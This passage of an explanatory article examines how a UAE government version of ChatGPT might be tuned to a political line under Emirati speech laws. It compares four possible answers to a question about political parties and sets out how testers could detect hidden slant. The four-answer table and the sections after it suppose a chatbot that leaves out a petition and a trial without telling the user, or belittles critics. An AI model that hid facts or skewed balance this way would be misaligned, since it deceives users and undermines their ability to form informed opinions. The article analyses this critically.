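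Under Article 25, publishing material to ridicule the state, or to damage the reputation of the state, its institutions or its founding leaders, carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 500,000 dirhams. Article 54 makes it an offence to create or modify an automated program to spread false news. The law predates ChatGPT's launch, and its drafters presumably had networks of fake social media accounts in mind.

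A separate media law, Federal Decree-Law No. 55 of 2023, also applies to digital media. It requires publishers to respect religious beliefs, the system of government, national symbols and the state's interests, with fines of up to 1 million dirhams. In September 2025 the UAE Media Council warned that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without official approval violates media standards.

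These laws mostly restrict what people may publish. They don't oblige a chatbot to praise the government, so OpenAI's exception for legal compliance would justify omitting information much more easily than adding a favourable opinion. But Article 52 treats official announcements as the standard of truth. If a chatbot may repeat the official account of an event but not a rival one, it can give a one-sided answer by obeying the law.

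The laws are also broad. It isn't obvious whether a private reply to one person counts as publishing, or when stating a fact damages the state's reputation. OpenAI would have to decide how much to remove, and a cautious company would probably remove some content that a court wouldn't punish.

In an emergency, the law could conflict with OpenAI's promise that people will have easy access to trustworthy safety information. During a flood, for example, officials might announce that a road is open while reliable local sources report that it is under water. If ChatGPT repeated those reports, it could contradict an official announcement during a disaster, when the penalties are highest. Under the Spec, models follow local law only as far as the red-line principles allow, and still provide safety-critical information where those principles require it. OpenAI has not shown how it would apply this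 in the UAE.

### One question, four possible answers

Suppose an Emirati student asks, *lēsh mā ʿindnā aḥzāb?* ("Why don't we have political parties?"). A full answer would explain that the UAE doesn't allow parties and that the rulers of the seven emirates choose the president. The 40-member Federal National Council advises the government. The rulers appoint half its members and select the voters who elect the rest.

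The answer would then give both sides. Supporters of the system say it brings stability and point to the tradition of taking problems directly to a ruler. Critics object that citizens can't vote their government out. In 2011 more than a hundred Emiratis petitioned for a fully elected council with real powers. In 2013 a court convicted 69 people of plotting to overthrow the government, in a trial that human rights organisations condemned as unfair.

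The chatbot could handle this material in four ways.

| Answer | Ordinary ChatGPT | Version for the government |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, in Emirati Arabic | Allowed | Allowed |
| The petition and trial left out, with a notice | Allowed only if the law requires the omission | Allowed |
| The petition and trial left out, without a notice | Not allowed | Not allowed if the law is the reason; possibly allowed if the customer requested it |
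| Critics mentioned, but presented as a few troublemakers | Not allowed | Possibly allowed on the customer's instruction |

OpenAI uses "localization" to mean giving the full answer in dialect. Such an answer can still respect local custom. In another of the Spec's examples, a user asks about the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why people value it and mentions that some of its rulings have drawn criticism. An answer about Emirati politics could follow the same pattern.

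**The disclosed omission** might end with a notice that information about criticism of the state is missing because of Emirati law. The student would know to look elsewhere but not what to look for. A notice that mentioned a trial would be more useful, although it would reveal part of what the law had removed. The Spec requires the notice to give the type of information omitted and the reason, but has no example of how specific the notice must be.

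**The undisclosed omission** would be the hardest for the student to detect, since every sentence in the answer could be true. The Spec treats deliberately withholding important information as a form of lying. In the government version, the rule that applies depends on why the facts are missing. If Emirati law requires the omission, the answer falls under the system-level rule on disclosure, which neither G42 nor a ministry can switch off. If a ministry merely prefers not to mention the trial, the answer falls under the user-level rule on honesty, which a developer can override. Users would therefore have more protection against censorship required by law than against censorship requested by a customer. OpenAI could close this gap by requiring disclosure in both cases.

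**The changed balance** covers all the topics but presents the government's view as fact and dismisses other views. In the ordinary ChatGPT, this would break the promise about the balance of facts. The legal exception would be a poor defence, because the Spec forbids undermining people's ability to form informed opinions even when the law requires changes. In the government version, it would resemble the affirmative action example, unless OpenAI decided that it was manipulation for an official chatbot to give such answers to a whole population.

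All these verdicts apply to a chatbot that is answering a question. If a civil servant asked for a speech defending the Emirati system, even ordinary ChatGPT should write a one-sided text, because the Spec allows it to argue for any point of view on request. A political line would therefore be a much smaller problem in a tool for writing speeches than in a service for residents.

### Should a company adapt a chatbot to a government's politics?

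OpenAI's argument begins with access, since few countries can build a leading model. OpenAI reports that governments want to work with it to shape the AI, not just receive a translated product. If it refused to follow local law, the country would probably have no ChatGPT, or would use a rival with fewer scruples. Adding a notice to censored answers would then be better than leaving users with censored answers and no notice.

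This argument works well for the consumer product, where OpenAI has promised the notice. It is weaker for a government version, because the UAE would still have the ordinary ChatGPT if OpenAI refused to build one with a political line.

Governments can reply that no model is neutral. A developer in San Francisco decides what counts as balanced, and experiments have found that models' political answers lean in particular directions and vary by language. The Decoder called AI models cultural products and pointed out that both the US and China try to control what they produce. Every state also expects its officials to present its policies, so an official chatbot that contradicted the foreign ministry would be strange.

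These are good reasons for a government chatbot to explain official policy clearly and label it as official, but they don't justify hiding that other views exist. A resident who reads a ministry's press release knows who wrote it, but if the same opinion came from a chatbot called ChatGPT, OpenAI's reputation could make it more credible.

Free-expression organisations object to the laws themselves. Human Rights Watch, among others, has criticised the 2021 law for vague offences that the authorities can use against peaceful critics. On this view, following local law means helping to enforce censorship, and a polite notice makes the censorship look normal. OpenAI lends support to this view in the Spec, where it wrote that refusing to discuss a polarising subject "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

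A government that runs a chatbot might also be able to see who asks about jailed activists, and people will stop asking if they suspect that it can. OpenAI's red lines rule out mass surveillance and persecution, but the company has not explained who could read the UAE version's conversations.

Albergotti expects governments to find AI models much harder to control than social media, and he doubts they will succeed. Small open models can run on a phone without any company's filter, and dissidents could share versions tuned to question their rulers. He also thinks most people want AI for work, not politics, so OpenAI can do good business under censorship. He sees bad publicity as the immediate risk.

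He is probably right that a determined person can get a forbidden answer, but a government can influence public opinion without stopping every such person. Most people who ask an official chatbot about a visa won't download another model to check its remarks about politics. A chatbot is also easier to steer than a social network in one respect, because a single instruction can affect every answer it gives, while censors on a network have to find and remove posts by millions of authors. AI may therefore make it harder for states to suppress information but easier for them to promote their own version of it.

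### How does the Estonian pilot compare?

Estonia is the only country that OpenAI named in its localization statement. The company is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students there as part of ChatGPT Edu, and has adapted it to local curricula and teaching methods. The statement includes no results from the pilot.

The Estonian project has a narrower purpose than the UAE project Semafor described. A maths tutor that follows the national syllabus does not need a position on the government, and anyone can compare its answers with the syllabus. The UAE version is reportedly tuned to a "political outlook" that nobody has published, so outsiders cannot check its answers against it.

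Even so, a curriculum has political content. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, which Russia's government disputes. Under the objectivity rule, a chatbot can plainly say that the occupation happened because the historical evidence is strong. For both Estonia and the UAE, the test is whether the evidence supports the local account and whether a student who asks about other accounts gets an honest answer.

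ChatGPT Edu is also a product for organisations, so the consumer promises may not fully cover Estonian students either. This matters less in Estonia because the press is free and people can publicly criticise a biased chatbot.

### What could outside testing show?

Researchers could easily test a public service for residents, but they would need the government or OpenAI to give them access to a tool for civil servants. A researcher in the UAE would also have to consider whether publishing the results, including any facts the chatbot had left out, might break the same laws.

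Testers with access to the UAE version could put the same questions to it and to the ordinary model it is based on, in Emirati, MSA and English. They would need to ask each question many times, because a model's answers vary. Raters would check the answers against a list of facts drawn up in advance, without knowing which version gave each answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ordinary model mentions the 2013 trial in 18 of 20 answers and the UAE version in 3 of 20. If both versions were equally likely to mention it, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance less than once in 500,000 tests.

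Testers should also include political questions about other countries. If the UAE version left out critics of Norway's government as often as critics of the UAE's, the cause would more likely be a general tendency toward short or cautious answers. Counting the notices would show how many of the omissions the model disclosed.

The comparison has to use the right base model, or testers could mistake ordinary differences between models for political tuning. Organisations in the UAE may be using older models than users elsewhere. According to Releasebot, OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Terra from two parts of ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, but customers whose requests it processes in the UAE will keep access for now.

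OpenAI published its own set of tests, Model Spec Evals, in March 2026. It covers as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible with a few examples, so it can reveal general problems but isn't designed to find a slant on Emirati politics. A failed test also wouldn't prove that anyone intended the result, since OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

Testing could show that the UAE version leaves out certain facts or favours the government more than the ordinary model does. Outsiders would need to see the contract, the chatbot's instructions or its training examples to find out whether the government asked for this and whether OpenAI agreed.
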